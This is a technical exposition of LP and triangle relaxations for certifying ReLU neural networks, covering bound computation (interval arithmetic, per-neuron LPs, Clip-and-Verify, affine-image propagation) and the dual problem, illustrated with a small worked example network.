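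With the triangle in place, there is no need to add l ≤ ẑ ≤ u as separate constraints. The chord inequality and x ≥ 0 together require u(ẑ − l)/(u − l) ≥ 0, so ẑ ≥ l. The chord inequality and x ≥ ẑ together give

$$\hat z\,(u - l) \le u(\hat z - l), \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad -l\,\hat z \le -l\,u.$$

Dividing by the positive number −l gives ẑ ≤ u.

### Stable neurons

If l is at least 0, the neuron is on throughout X and x = ẑ. If u is at most 0, it is off throughout X and x = 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls these neurons stably active and stably inactive. Neither kind needs a relaxation, since both are already linear on X.

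The chord formula gives wrong results for these neurons. With l = 1 and u = 3, it becomes x ≤ 3(ẑ − 1)/2. At ẑ = 2 this requires x ≤ 1.5, which contradicts x ≥ ẑ. In general, when l is positive, the chord inequality and x ≥ ẑ together require ẑ ≥ u, although the true preactivation never exceeds u. For a neuron in the first layer, this makes the program infeasible if u is loose and restricts it to inputs at which ẑ = u if u is exact.

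Both outcomes can lead to a false certificate. By convention, the maximum over an empty set is −∞, which is below every safe limit. For the other case, suppose ẑ is an input between 1 and 3 and the objective is −x. The true maximum is −1, but the faulty program returns −3.

Wong and Kolter's main text states that the relaxation is exact when both bounds have the same sign. This is not true of the three inequalities taken literally, but it is true of the full program in their appendix, which uses the exact equation, x = ẑ or x = 0, for every stable neuron.

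Anderson and colleagues instead assume that l ≤ 0 ≤ u for every neuron. Replacing a positive l or a negative u with 0 always achieves this, and the new bounds are looser but still valid. Setting l to 0 turns the chord inequality into x ≤ ẑ, and setting u to 0 turns it into x ≤ 0, so in both cases the three inequalities reduce to the exact equation. The one exception is a neuron whose bounds are both 0. The chord formula then divides by zero, and Wong and Kolter's version becomes 0 ≤ 0, which puts no upper limit on x. The correct constraint is x = 0.

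### The program for the whole network

Applying these rules to every neuron in every layer gives the full relaxation, written here with the biases shown:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat f^* = \max\;\; & c^\top x^{[K]} \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & x^{[0]} \in X, \\
& \hat z^{[k]} = W^{[k-1]}x^{[k-1]} + b^{[k-1]} \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K, \\
\text{and, for neuron } i \text{ of layer } k,\;\; & x_i \ge 0,\;\; x_i \ge \hat z_i,\;\; (u_i - l_i)\,x_i \le u_i(\hat z_i - l_i) \quad \text{if } l_i < 0 < u_i, \\
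& x_i = \hat z_i \quad \text{if } l_i \ge 0, \\
& x_i = 0 \quad \text{if } u_i \le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The last three lines leave out the layer index k on $x_i$, $\hat z_i$, $l_i$ and $u_i$. The variables are the inputs, the preactivations and the activations. All the constraints are linear because every $l_i$ and $u_i$ is a constant computed before solving the program. The input determines every later layer in the exact problem but not in the relaxation, where the solver can set an unstable neuron's activation to any value in a vertical slice of its triangle and the next layer receives that value.

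The number of variables and constraints in the program grows linearly with the number of inputs and neurons. For a network with $n_0$ inputs restricted to a box and N neurons, U of them unstable, the program has $n_0 + 2N$ variables. Its constraints are $2n_0$ inequalities for the box, N equations for the preactivations, 3U inequalities for the unstable neurons and N − U equations for the stable ones.

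Suppose a digit classifier has 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and 60 of the 200 neurons are unstable. If the final scores go into the objective, where they need no ReLU, the linear program has 1,184 variables and 2,088 constraints. Using the equations to eliminate every preactivation and every stable neuron leaves 844 variables and 1,748 inequalities. Solving the problem exactly, with one linear program per activation pattern, might require up to $2^{60}$ programs, or about $10^{18}$.

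Wong and Kolter consider even a linear program impractical to solve with a standard solver for every image and every rival class. Their faster method uses the dual problem.

### Why the LP value is an upper bound

To show that f* ≤ f̂*, it is enough to show that every run of the network on an input in X gives a feasible point of the linear program. Take any x in X, run the network on it, and record all the preactivations and activations. The input constraint holds because x is in X, and the preactivations satisfy the affine equations because the network computes them that way. The activations of stable neurons satisfy their exact equations.

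For an unstable neuron, ReLU(ẑ) is at least 0 and at least ẑ by definition, so only the chord inequality remains. If ẑ ≤ 0, the activation is 0 and the chord is at least 0, because ẑ ≥ l. If ẑ > 0, the activation is ẑ, and the chord is higher by

$$\frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l} - \hat z \;=\; \frac{-l\,(u - \hat z)}{u - l} \;\ge\; 0,$$

since −l is positive and ẑ ≤ u.

The recorded run therefore satisfies every constraint, and its objective value is $c^\top x^{[K]}$ in both problems. The linear program maximises over all true runs and possibly other points, so its maximum is at least f*. The maximum exists because X is bounded and each unstable activation lies between 0 and u.

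The argument requires valid preactivation bounds, because even one wrong bound may make the program exclude real runs. Take the example network, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, on the square [−1, 1]². Suppose someone mistakenly sets u = 0.5 for both hidden neurons. The triangles then cap both activations at 0.5, so the output neuron appears to be off everywhere and the program returns 0. The true maximum is 1, so any limit from 0 up to 1 would receive a false certificate. Loose but valid bounds are safe to use because they can only raise f̂*.

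### What the LP value settles

When the safe limit is subtracted from the objective, f̂* ≤ 0 certifies the property, but f̂* > 0 is inconclusive because f* may still be on either side of 0. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) states the problem as a minimisation and counts a property as verified when the lower bound is positive. Otherwise, the property's status is unknown until someone refines the bound or finds a counterexample.

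When an attempt to certify the network fails, the solver still returns an optimal point, which includes an input from X. If the real network gives an unsafe output on that input, the network is unsafe. If the output is safe, X may still contain an unsafe input.

Suppose the linear programs prove that eight of the nine rival classes cannot outscore the true class, but fail to prove it for the ninth. The image remains uncertified, but an exact solver then has to check only the ninth class.

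Wong and Kolter suggest using the one-sided verdict to screen incoming images. A screening program tries to certify that the predicted class is constant in a box of radius ε around each image, and flags the image if it fails. If an attacker has changed the predicted class of a correctly classified image by altering each pixel by at most ε, the box around the altered image contains the original, which the network classifies differently. No sound verifier can certify that box, so the program flags the image. It also flags some harmless images, because they are close to a class boundary or because the relaxation is loose. It can miss changes larger than ε, because an adversarial example can itself be certifiable.

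### The same program from a mixed-integer formulation

The triangle also arises from an exact encoding of the ReLU. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable δ that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and impose

$$x \le u\,\delta, \qquad x \le \hat z - l(1 - \delta), \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge \hat z, \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

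If δ = 0, the first inequality gives x ≤ 0, so x = 0. Then x ≥ ẑ requires ẑ ≤ 0, and the second inequality becomes ẑ ≥ l, which already holds. If δ = 1, the second inequality becomes x ≤ ẑ, so x = ẑ. This requires ẑ ≥ 0, and the first inequality becomes x ≤ u, which already holds. The five conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and maximising over all the variables gives f*. The worst-case running time remains exponential because the solver may have to try many combinations of the δ's.

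To turn this into a linear program, let δ take any value between 0 and 1. One can then eliminate it by asking which pairs (ẑ, x) have a suitable δ. The two upper bounds on x rearrange to

$$\frac{x}{u} \;\le\; \delta \;\le\; \frac{\hat z - l - x}{-l}.$$

The left end is at least 0 because x ≥ 0, and the right end is at most 1 because x ≥ ẑ. A suitable δ therefore exists exactly when the left end does not exceed the right end. Multiplying that condition by u and by −l, both positive, gives −lx ≤ u(ẑ − l) − ux, or

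$$(u - l)\,x \le u(\hat z - l).$$

This is the chord inequality, so relaxing the whole-number condition produces exactly the triangle. Tjeng and colleagues note that the result is Ehlers's relaxation.

A fractional δ describes a neuron that is partly on. With l = −2 and u = 2, the point ẑ = 0, x = 1 is in the triangle and requires δ = 0.5. This point is halfway between (−2, 0), where the neuron is fully off, and (2, 2), where it is fully on. A real ReLU outputs x = 0 when ẑ = 0, but the linear program also permits x = 1.

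The same elimination shows why the bounds l and u in the encoding matter. Three of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss replace these bounds with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The encoding is still exact for whole-number δ, but after relaxation the chord inequality becomes x ≤ (ẑ + M)/2, which describes a larger triangle. With l = −1 and u = 3, M is 3, and at ẑ = 0 the neuron's activation can reach 1.5, compared with 0.75 under the original bounds.

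Mixed-integer solvers also use the relaxation. They solve the linear program first and, if the result is inconclusive, fix some δ at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, then solve a new linear program in each. Tjeng and colleagues tested their solver on a convolutional digit classifier trained with Wong and Kolter's robust training method, with ε = 0.1. The median number of search nodes was 0 and the mean was 1.91, so the solver never had to branch for at least half of the images. The mean time per image was 3.52 seconds, all but 0.08 seconds of which went into computing the preactivation bounds. This is evidence that relaxed programs can come close to deciding whether a network is robust when the network has been trained to suit them, but it is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

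### The example network

On the square [−1, 1]², the preactivations $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both range from −2 to 2, so both hidden neurons are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2. Their chord inequalities are

$$h_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1, \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1.$$

Adding them cancels $x_2$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. The true maximum of the sum is 2.

The output neuron needs bounds too. Its preactivation is $h_1 + h_2 - 1$. Over the relaxed first layer, its smallest value is −1, when both hidden activations are 0, and its largest is 3 − 1 = 2. With l = −1 and u = 2, the chord inequality for the output is $z \le \tfrac23(h_1 + h_2)$. After eliminating the preactivations, the whole program has five variables and thirteen inequalities:

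$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\;\; & z \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & -1 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad -1 \le x_2 \le 1, \\
& h_1 \ge 0, \qquad h_1 \ge x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1, \\
& h_2 \ge 0, \qquad h_2 \ge x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1, \\
& z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge h_1 + h_2 - 1, \qquad z \le \tfrac23(h_1 + h_2).
\end{aligned}$$

Since $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 3, z is at most 2. The point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$, z = 2 satisfies all the constraints, so the LP value is f̂* = 2. The exact maximum is f* = 1, so the relaxation error is 1.

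The safe limit for this network is 1.5, and f̂* is above it, so the linear program fails to certify the network even though it is safe. Running the network on the solver's input (1, 0) doesn't settle the question either, because the hidden activations there are both actually 1 and the output is 1, which is within the limit. The same happens for every limit from 1 up to, but not including, 2. The program would certify the network if the limit were 2.5. With a limit of 0.5 it would fail, but running the network on (1, 0) would prove the network unsafe.

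All of the error comes from the hidden layer. At the optimum, the output neuron is at the corner (2, 2) of its triangle, where the chord meets the ReLU graph.

The result also depends on the bounds for the output neuron. Its true preactivation range is [−1, 1]. With those bounds, the triangle would keep the preactivation at or below 1, and the LP value would be exactly 1. Anderson and colleagues assume such tight bounds in their theory, but in this example finding the tight upper bound is the same problem as finding f*.

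### Why triangles do not give the hull of the network

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU equation. Salman and colleagues stress that it is not the tightest convex relaxation of the whole problem's feasible set.

For some networks, the triangle relaxation gives exactly the convex hull of the output set. One example is the network with the L-shaped output set, whose outputs are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ for $t$ in [−1, 1]. Adding the chord inequalities $h_1 \le (t+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-t)/2$ gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$, so the relaxed outputs fill exactly the solid triangle that is the hull of the L.

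In the example network, the linear program is a much looser relaxation than the convex hull of the network's true runs. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of true runs. If such an average has $x_1 = 1$, every run in it must also have $x_1 = 1$, because no input in the square has a larger $x_1$. All of those runs have $h_1 + h_2 = 2$, so the average does too. But the linear program allows $h_1 + h_2 = 3$ at $x_1 = 1$, so its feasible set is larger than the hull.

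The extra points exist because each triangle depends only on the range of its own preactivation. The two hidden preactivations, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, come from the same two inputs, so their possible pairs form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). This diamond covers half the area of the box [−2, 2]². If the preactivations could take every pair of values in the box, the two triangles together would describe the hull of the layer exactly.

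At the solver's optimal point, both preactivations are 1 and both activations are 1.5. This point is a weighted average of two states, with weight 3/4 on the state in which both preactivations are 2 and 1/4 on the state in which both are −2. No input in the square can produce either state, because the first would require $x_1 = 2$ and the second $x_1 = -2$. The relaxation applies the constraints on $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the average, whose preactivations some input in the square can produce, but not to the two states.

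Tjeng and colleagues likewise note that the relaxed version of their encoding is as tight as possible if nothing is known about ẑ except its bounds. When ẑ is an affine function of bounded earlier variables, one can add further valid inequalities. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) describes an ideal set of inequalities for one such neuron, but the set is exponentially large.

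Unless P = NP, the triangles fail to give the hull of all true runs for some networks. If they gave it for every network, the linear program would always return f*, because a linear function has the same maximum over the hull as over the runs themselves. The exact problem, which is NP-hard, could then be solved in polynomial time.

### From exact solvers to standalone bounds

Ehlers used the triangle within an exact solver, Planet, rather than as a certificate in its own right. Planet searches over the on/off states of the neurons using a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false assignments satisfying a list of logical clauses. This program chooses the state of one neuron at a time. Before each choice, a linear programming solver checks whether an unsafe output is still possible, using the exact equations for neurons whose state the search has fixed and triangles for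 the others.

If the linear program has no solution, the solver can discard every activation pattern that agrees with the choices made so far. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, doing this after ten choices rules out $2^{290}$ patterns. The solver also looks for a small subset of the choices that is enough to cause the conflict and records it as a new clause, so it never tries that combination again.

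On the example network, a search of this kind succeeds where the single linear program fails. With no state fixed, the LP value is 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. If $h_1$ is off, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 \le 2$, so the output's chord gives z ≤ 4/3, which is within the limit. If $h_1$ is on, the program can still reach 2 at the input (1, 1) by setting $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the search has to fix $h_2$ as well. The sum is $2x_1 \le 2$ with $h_2$ on and $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ with $h_2$ off. Both cases give z ≤ 4/3, so the network is safe. The search takes five linear programs, while the hidden layer has only four activation patterns, so it saves no work here over checking each pattern. It is more useful in larger networks, where one relaxed program can eliminate many patterns.

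Wong and Kolter dropped the search and used the relaxed maximum itself as the certificate, giving up completeness. They wanted a bound they could compute quickly enough to use at every step of training, and they considered exact search too slow for this. Anderson and colleagues credit them with introducing the linear programming approach, but Wong and Kolter point out that Ehlers had already used the same inequalities as one step in an exact solver.

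More recent verifiers combine the two approaches. Zhou and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. It splits the problem into subproblems, as Ehlers did, but bounds each one quickly without a general-purpose linear programming solver. Zhou and colleagues still name the Planet relaxation as a way to bound a ReLU.

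## Where the bounds on each neuron come from

The preactivation bounds l and u are constants in the linear program, so one needs them for every neuron before writing the program down. Because they depend on the input set as well as the weights, a new photograph or a new ε requires new bounds.

Any valid bounds give a sound certificate, but loose ones give large triangles. The chord is furthest above the ReLU at ẑ = 0, where the height of the triangle is

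$$\frac{u(0-l)}{u-l} = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

This height is always smaller than both u and −l, so a neuron whose range barely crosses zero loosens the relaxation only slightly. Bounds of [−0.1, 5] give a height of 0.098, while [−2, 2] give a height of 1. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. If a neuron's true range is [0.1, 2] but the best known lower bound is −1, the program has to use a triangle of height 2/3 instead of an exact equation.

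### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, also known as interval bound propagation, which passes a range for each neuron from one layer to the next. Suppose that the activations feeding a layer satisfy p ≤ x ≤ q. To find the largest possible preactivation, take the upper end of each range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. With $W^+ = \max(W, 0)$ and $W^- = \min(W, 0)$, entry by entry, this gives

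$$u = W^+ q + W^- p + b, \qquad l = W^+ p + W^- q + b.$$

The layer's activations then lie between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), which become the p and q of the next layer. The computation takes a few matrix multiplications per layer, so its running time grows linearly with the number of layers.

In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds if X is a box. The input coordinates vary independently, so a single input can set every coordinate to the endpoint that minimizes, or maximizes, a neuron's pre-activation. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use only interval arithmetic for that layer.

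In later layers the activations depend on each other, and interval arithmetic ignores this. In the example network, both hidden activations range over [0, 2], so the output's preactivation $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ gets the bounds [−1, 3]. No input reaches the upper bound of 3, which requires $h_1 = h_2 = 2$, because $h_1$ is 2 only at the input (1, 1) and $h_2$ is 2 only at (1, −1).

The error can grow quickly with depth. For example, suppose a network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two neurons per layer. Its odd layers compute the sum and difference of the two values they receive, and its even layers compute half the sum and half the difference, which undoes the previous layer. If the biases centre every preactivation on 10, every neuron is always on, with a true range of [8, 12] in odd layers and [9, 11] in even ones. Interval arithmetic doubles the width at every odd layer after the first, and the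 even layers don't reduce it. By layer 7 its bounds are [−6, 26], so a neuron that never drops below 8 gets a triangle of height 4.9. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also describes how over-approximated bounds grow as they pass through the layers and make the relaxation significantly weaker.

Loose early bounds worsen the final result even if a better method is used afterwards. Suppose someone computes the hidden bounds of the example network on the larger square [−2, 2]² and reuses them on [−1, 1]². The bounds are valid, but they are [−4, 4] instead of [−2, 2]. The chords become $h_i \le \tfrac12 \hat z_i + 2$, which allows $h_1 + h_2$ to reach 5. The output's preactivation can then reach 4, which raises the LP value from 2 to 4. Since f* = 1, doubling the width of the two hidden bounds triples the relaxation error from 1 to 3.

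Tjeng and colleagues measured how this kind of reuse affects their exact solver, using the small convolutional digit classifier from the previous section. They computed one set of bounds for all valid images, with pixels between 0 and 1, instead of a new set for the box around each test image. The mean time for the final solve rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the mean number of search nodes rose from 1.91 to about 650. Loose bounds slow down an exact solver, whereas they cause a single linear program to fail to certify more images.

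### Two linear programs per neuron

A tighter method uses the relaxation itself. To bound neuron i of layer k, solve

$$\max \text{ and } \min \;\; \hat z_i^{[k]} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^{[0]} \in X \;\text{ and the relaxed constraints of layers } 1,\dots,k-1.$$

The triangles of layers 1 to k − 1 need bounds of their own, so the method must work from input to output. It bounds the neurons in layer 1, builds their triangles, uses those to bound layer 2, and so on. Every true run of the network satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the bounds are valid at each step. The neurons within a layer can be bounded in any order, as *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes.

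These bounds are never looser than those from interval arithmetic, and they can be much tighter because all the constraints must hold for the same input. In the network of sums and differences above, every neuron is stable, so each program contains only exact equations and gives the true range at any depth. In the example network, the programs bound the output's preactivation to [−1, 2], while interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3].

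The drawback is the number of programs, which is twice the number of neurons. For three networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, all trained with Wong and Kolter's approach, the counts per image are:

| Network | ReLUs | Linear programs for all bounds | Unstable neurons per image (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits, ε = 0.1 | 4,804 | 9,608 | 121 |
| Large convolutional network, digits, ε = 0.1 | 48,064 | 96,128 | 312 |
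| Residual network, colour images, ε = 8/255 | 107,496 | 214,992 | 1,906 |

Certifying one digit takes nine further programs, one per rival class, and all nine can share the same bounds. For the smallest network, finding the bounds therefore takes about a thousand times as many programs as using them. A test set of 10,000 digits would need 96 million programs. Salman and colleagues point out that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

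As the last column shows, most neurons in these networks are stable, and once a neuron's sign is known, a tighter bound would not change the program. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. On the small digit network, this reduced the mean time to compute bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image. The mean number of search nodes stayed at 1.91, so the formulation was no weaker.

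The saving is smaller when more neurons are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues also trained the small architecture with adversarial examples instead of linear programming bounds. The resulting network averaged 546 unstable neurons per image, and verification took 136 seconds instead of 3.5.

### Exact bounds

The tightest possible bounds come from solving the same maximisation and minimisation problems with the ReLU equations left exact. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes a family of such procedures, which require solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron. These programs get harder with depth because each one contains all the ReLUs of the earlier layers.

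Tjeng and colleagues classify bounding methods by how far back towards the input the program reaches and which ReLUs it keeps exact. Interval arithmetic reaches back one layer and treats that layer's activations as independent. The linear programs reach back to the input and relax every ReLU. Exact bounding also reaches back to the input but keeps every ReLU exact. Intermediate methods keep a few ReLUs exact or reach back only a few layers. One can also stop an exact solver early, because it maintains a valid upper bound that only tightens as it runs.

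Solving every program to optimality is rarely worthwhile. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* reports that exact tightening quickly takes more time than it saves later, and therefore uses only linear programs.

On the example network, all three methods agree on the hidden layer, where the bounds are [−2, 2]. They differ only on the output neuron:

| Method | Bounds on the output's preactivation | Triangle height | LP value |
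|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 3] | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Linear programs | [−1, 2] | 0.67 | 2 |
| Exact | [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 1 |

The rest of the program is the same in all three cases. With interval bounds, the output's chord is $z \le \tfrac34(h_1 + h_2)$, and since $h_1 + h_2$ can reach 3, $z$ can reach 2.25. With exact bounds, the chord and $z \ge h_1 + h_2 - 1$ together imply $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, so $z$ is at most 1.

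Only the exact bounds certify the network against its limit of 1.5. But the exact upper bound of 1 is f* itself, so computing it already shows that the network is safe, and the linear program is unnecessary.

### The assumption that all bounds are tight

Theoretical papers often assume exact bounds anyway. Anderson and colleagues mention efficient methods for approximating the bounds, but write that "we consider the bounds to be tight". They mean that for each l and each u, some input in X attains that bound.

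For a single layer of ReLUs, the assumption is easy to satisfy. Each preactivation is an affine function of the input, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range over a box, and two linear programs per neuron give it over any other polytope. Anderson and colleagues prove their main results about the linear program for this case.

Assuming tight bounds is a much stronger assumption in deeper networks. Finding the exact upper bound on a neuron in layer k means solving a certification problem for the first k layers, with that neuron's preactivation as the objective, and this problem is NP-hard in general. For a network with a single output neuron that ends in a ReLU, the assumption rules out any relaxation error. The triangle keeps z at or below u, so if u is exact and positive, maximising z over the relaxation always returns f*. In the example, a theory that assumes tight bounds would predict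 a relaxation error of 0, while a verifier has an error of 1 with linear programming bounds and 1.25 with interval bounds.

The same paper assumes that l ≤ 0 ≤ u, which conflicts with tightness for stable neurons. If a neuron's true range is [1, 3], for example, the tight lower bound is 1, but the assumption allows at most 0. The conflict is harmless because the relaxation is still exact with l = 0.

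Certificates from loose bounds are still sound, but results about the size of the error in deep networks need careful interpretation. Those that assume tight bounds apply to a linear program that generally takes too long to construct.

In practice, verifiers usually accept looser bounds in the hidden layers because they are faster to compute. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) uses a stronger relaxation than the triangle for the final layer, but for each hidden neuron it takes the tighter of two bounds, one from interval arithmetic and one from Wong and Kolter's method, which needs only a backward pass through the network.

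### Clip-and-Verify

When an exact verifier splits a problem by fixing neurons or cutting up the input box, each subproblem covers fewer inputs, so every neuron's range may shrink. Zhou and colleagues observe that existing verifiers nevertheless compute the bounds on hidden neurons only once, at the start, because updating them for every subproblem would take more computation than it saves. Their Clip-and-Verify method, from December 2025, updates the bounds with little computation.

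It relies on information that the verifier already has. For each neuron, α,β-CROWN computes two affine functions of the input, one that never exceeds the preactivation and one that is never below it. The minimum or maximum of an affine function $a^\top x + c$ over a box with centre $\hat x$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$ has a simple formula:

$$a^\top \hat x + c \;\mp\; \sum_j |a_j|\,\epsilon_j.$$

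If the box shrinks, the verifier can evaluate the stored functions again and get tighter bounds for every neuron. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for computing new functions.

The method shrinks the box using linear inequalities that every remaining input must satisfy, a step Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping. Some of these inequalities come from the splits. Others come from the property itself, because the method can ignore any input that the affine bounds already prove safe.

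The same idea certifies the example network. The hidden chords imply that the output's preactivation is at most $x_1 + 1$, so only inputs with $x_1 > 0.5$ could break the limit of 1.5. On the remaining box, [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1], both hidden preactivations lie in [−0.5, 2], and their chords tighten to $h_i \le 0.8\,\hat z_i + 0.4$. Adding them gives

$$h_1 + h_2 - 1 \;\le\; 1.6\,x_1 - 0.2 \;\le\; 1.4,$$

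so the network is safe. This proof needs no exact bounds and no splitting into activation patterns.

Relaxed clipping fails when an inequality cuts the box diagonally. The condition $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ removes half of the square [−1, 1]², but the smallest box around the remaining half is still the whole square. Complete clipping uses the inequality directly. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ from $2x_1 + x_2$ can only raise its value on the remaining half, because $x_1 + x_2$ is not positive there. The maximum of the resulting expression over the full square, $|2-\beta| + |1-\beta|$, is therefore an upper bound for $2x_1 + x_2$ on that half. The bound is 3 at β = 0, where the inequality is not used, and 1 at β = 1, which is the true maximum on the half.

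With one inequality, the best β is always either zero or a point where a coefficient changes sign, so complete clipping can find it by sorting those points. With several inequalities, it adjusts one β at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with a commercial linear programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round and the solver took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

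Complete clipping greatly reduced the number of subproblems but did not always save time. On the lsnc benchmark, it cut the number of subproblems by 96 per cent, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, it cut the number by 79 per cent and the time from 281 to 169 seconds. On the nn4sys benchmark, it halved the number but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, and relaxed clipping alone took less time than either.

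Clipping only slightly increased the number of properties proved on most benchmarks. With complete clipping, for example, the verifier proved 126 properties instead of 119 on a set of image classifiers where at most 168 were provable. Clipping helped most clearly on controllers for small aircraft, where the input set is a large region of physical states. On the hardest of these problems, the verifier ran out of time after three days both without clipping and with relaxed clipping, but finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping.

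### Affine-image propagation

Even exact bounds on every neuron lose information, because they describe a layer as a box. In the example network's hidden layer, the preactivation pairs that actually occur form a diamond with half the area of that box.

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this geometric loss. Their input sets are Euclidean balls, which contain every input within a given straight-line distance of the nominal one. Boxes fit balls badly in high dimensions. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a digit image with 784 pixels.

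An earlier method by the same group, SDP-CROWN, intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. But multiplying by a weight matrix generally rotates an ellipsoid, and an enclosure that cannot rotate may be far too wide in some directions. The new method also keeps the set

$$\{\,Wx + b : x \text{ in the ellipsoid of the previous layer}\,\},$$

the affine image of the name. In the first layer this is exactly the set of preactivations that occur. In later layers the affine map adds no error of its own, though errors from earlier layers remain. Using this set requires semidefinite constraints, which are more expensive than linear ones, so Chiu and colleagues replace them with a simpler condition that is sufficient for a valid bound.

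On five networks trained without any limit on how fast the output may change with the input, the method certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more of the images than the best earlier method. With branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into subproblems and bounds each one separately, the gain was 27 to 63.5 points. On one digit classifier, the certified share rose from 33 to 90.5 per cent. On networks trained so that the output changes slowly with the input, the older ellipsoids already fit well, so the gain over SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points.

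Part of the improvement comes from choosing better linear bounds on the ReLUs, which tightened the results even without the affine image. The experiments also cover only Euclidean balls. They are strong evidence that per-neuron intervals are a poor description for those input sets, but they do not measure how much certificates for boxes would improve.

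## The dual problem: fast bounds and checkable certificates

The LP value of the example network came from adding up the chord inequalities. Any such sum proves an upper bound, no matter how it was found. The dual problem is to find the sum that proves the lowest upper bound. For a ReLU network, one backward pass through the layers produces a valid sum that often proves a good bound, so a verifier can avoid calling a linear programming solver thousands of times per image.

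### Weak duality

Collect all the variables of a linear program in one vector v, and write the program as maximising $q^\top v$ subject to $Av \le g$. Each row is one inequality, and an equation counts as two. Now choose a multiplier $y_i \ge 0$ for every row, multiply each inequality by its multiplier, and add them all up. If the left side of the sum is exactly the objective, so that $y^\top A = q^\top$, then every feasible v satisfies

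$$q^\top v = y^\top A v \le y^\top g.$$

The number $y^\top g$ is therefore an upper bound on the LP value, and hence on f*. This is called weak duality. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

In the example network, four of the thirteen inequalities are enough:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $z - \tfrac23 h_1 - \tfrac23 h_2 \le 0$ | 1 |
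| $h_1 - \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 \le 1$ | 2/3 |
| $h_2 - \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 \le 1$ | 2/3 |
| $x_1 \le 1$ | 2/3 |

In the sum, $h_1$, $h_2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ all cancel, which leaves z ≤ 2.

The dual problem is also a linear program, and it minimises $y^\top g$ over all valid multipliers. By strong duality, which holds for every linear program with an optimal solution, the dual's minimum equals the maximum of the original program. Here no valid multipliers can prove a bound below 2, because the relaxation contains a point with z = 2.

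### The dual of the network program

The same recipe works layer by layer for a K-layer network. Give the equation for each preactivation a multiplier ν, which may have either sign because an equation holds in both directions. Give the three sides of each unstable neuron's triangle the multipliers μ, τ and λ, all at least 0:

$$x \ge 0 \;\;(\mu), \qquad x \ge \hat z \;\;(\tau), \qquad (u-l)\,x \le u(\hat z - l) \;\;(\lambda).$$

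Now add to the objective $c^\top x^{[K]}$, for every layer k, the term

$$\nu^{[k]\top}\big(W^{[k-1]}x^{[k-1]} + b^{[k-1]} - \hat z^{[k]}\big)$$

and, for every unstable neuron, the term

$$\mu x + \tau(x - \hat z) + \lambda\big(u(\hat z - l) - (u-l)x\big).$$

At a feasible point, the first kind of term is 0 and the second is at least 0, so the enlarged expression is at least as large as the objective. Its maximum is therefore an upper bound, even when x and ẑ are unrestricted.

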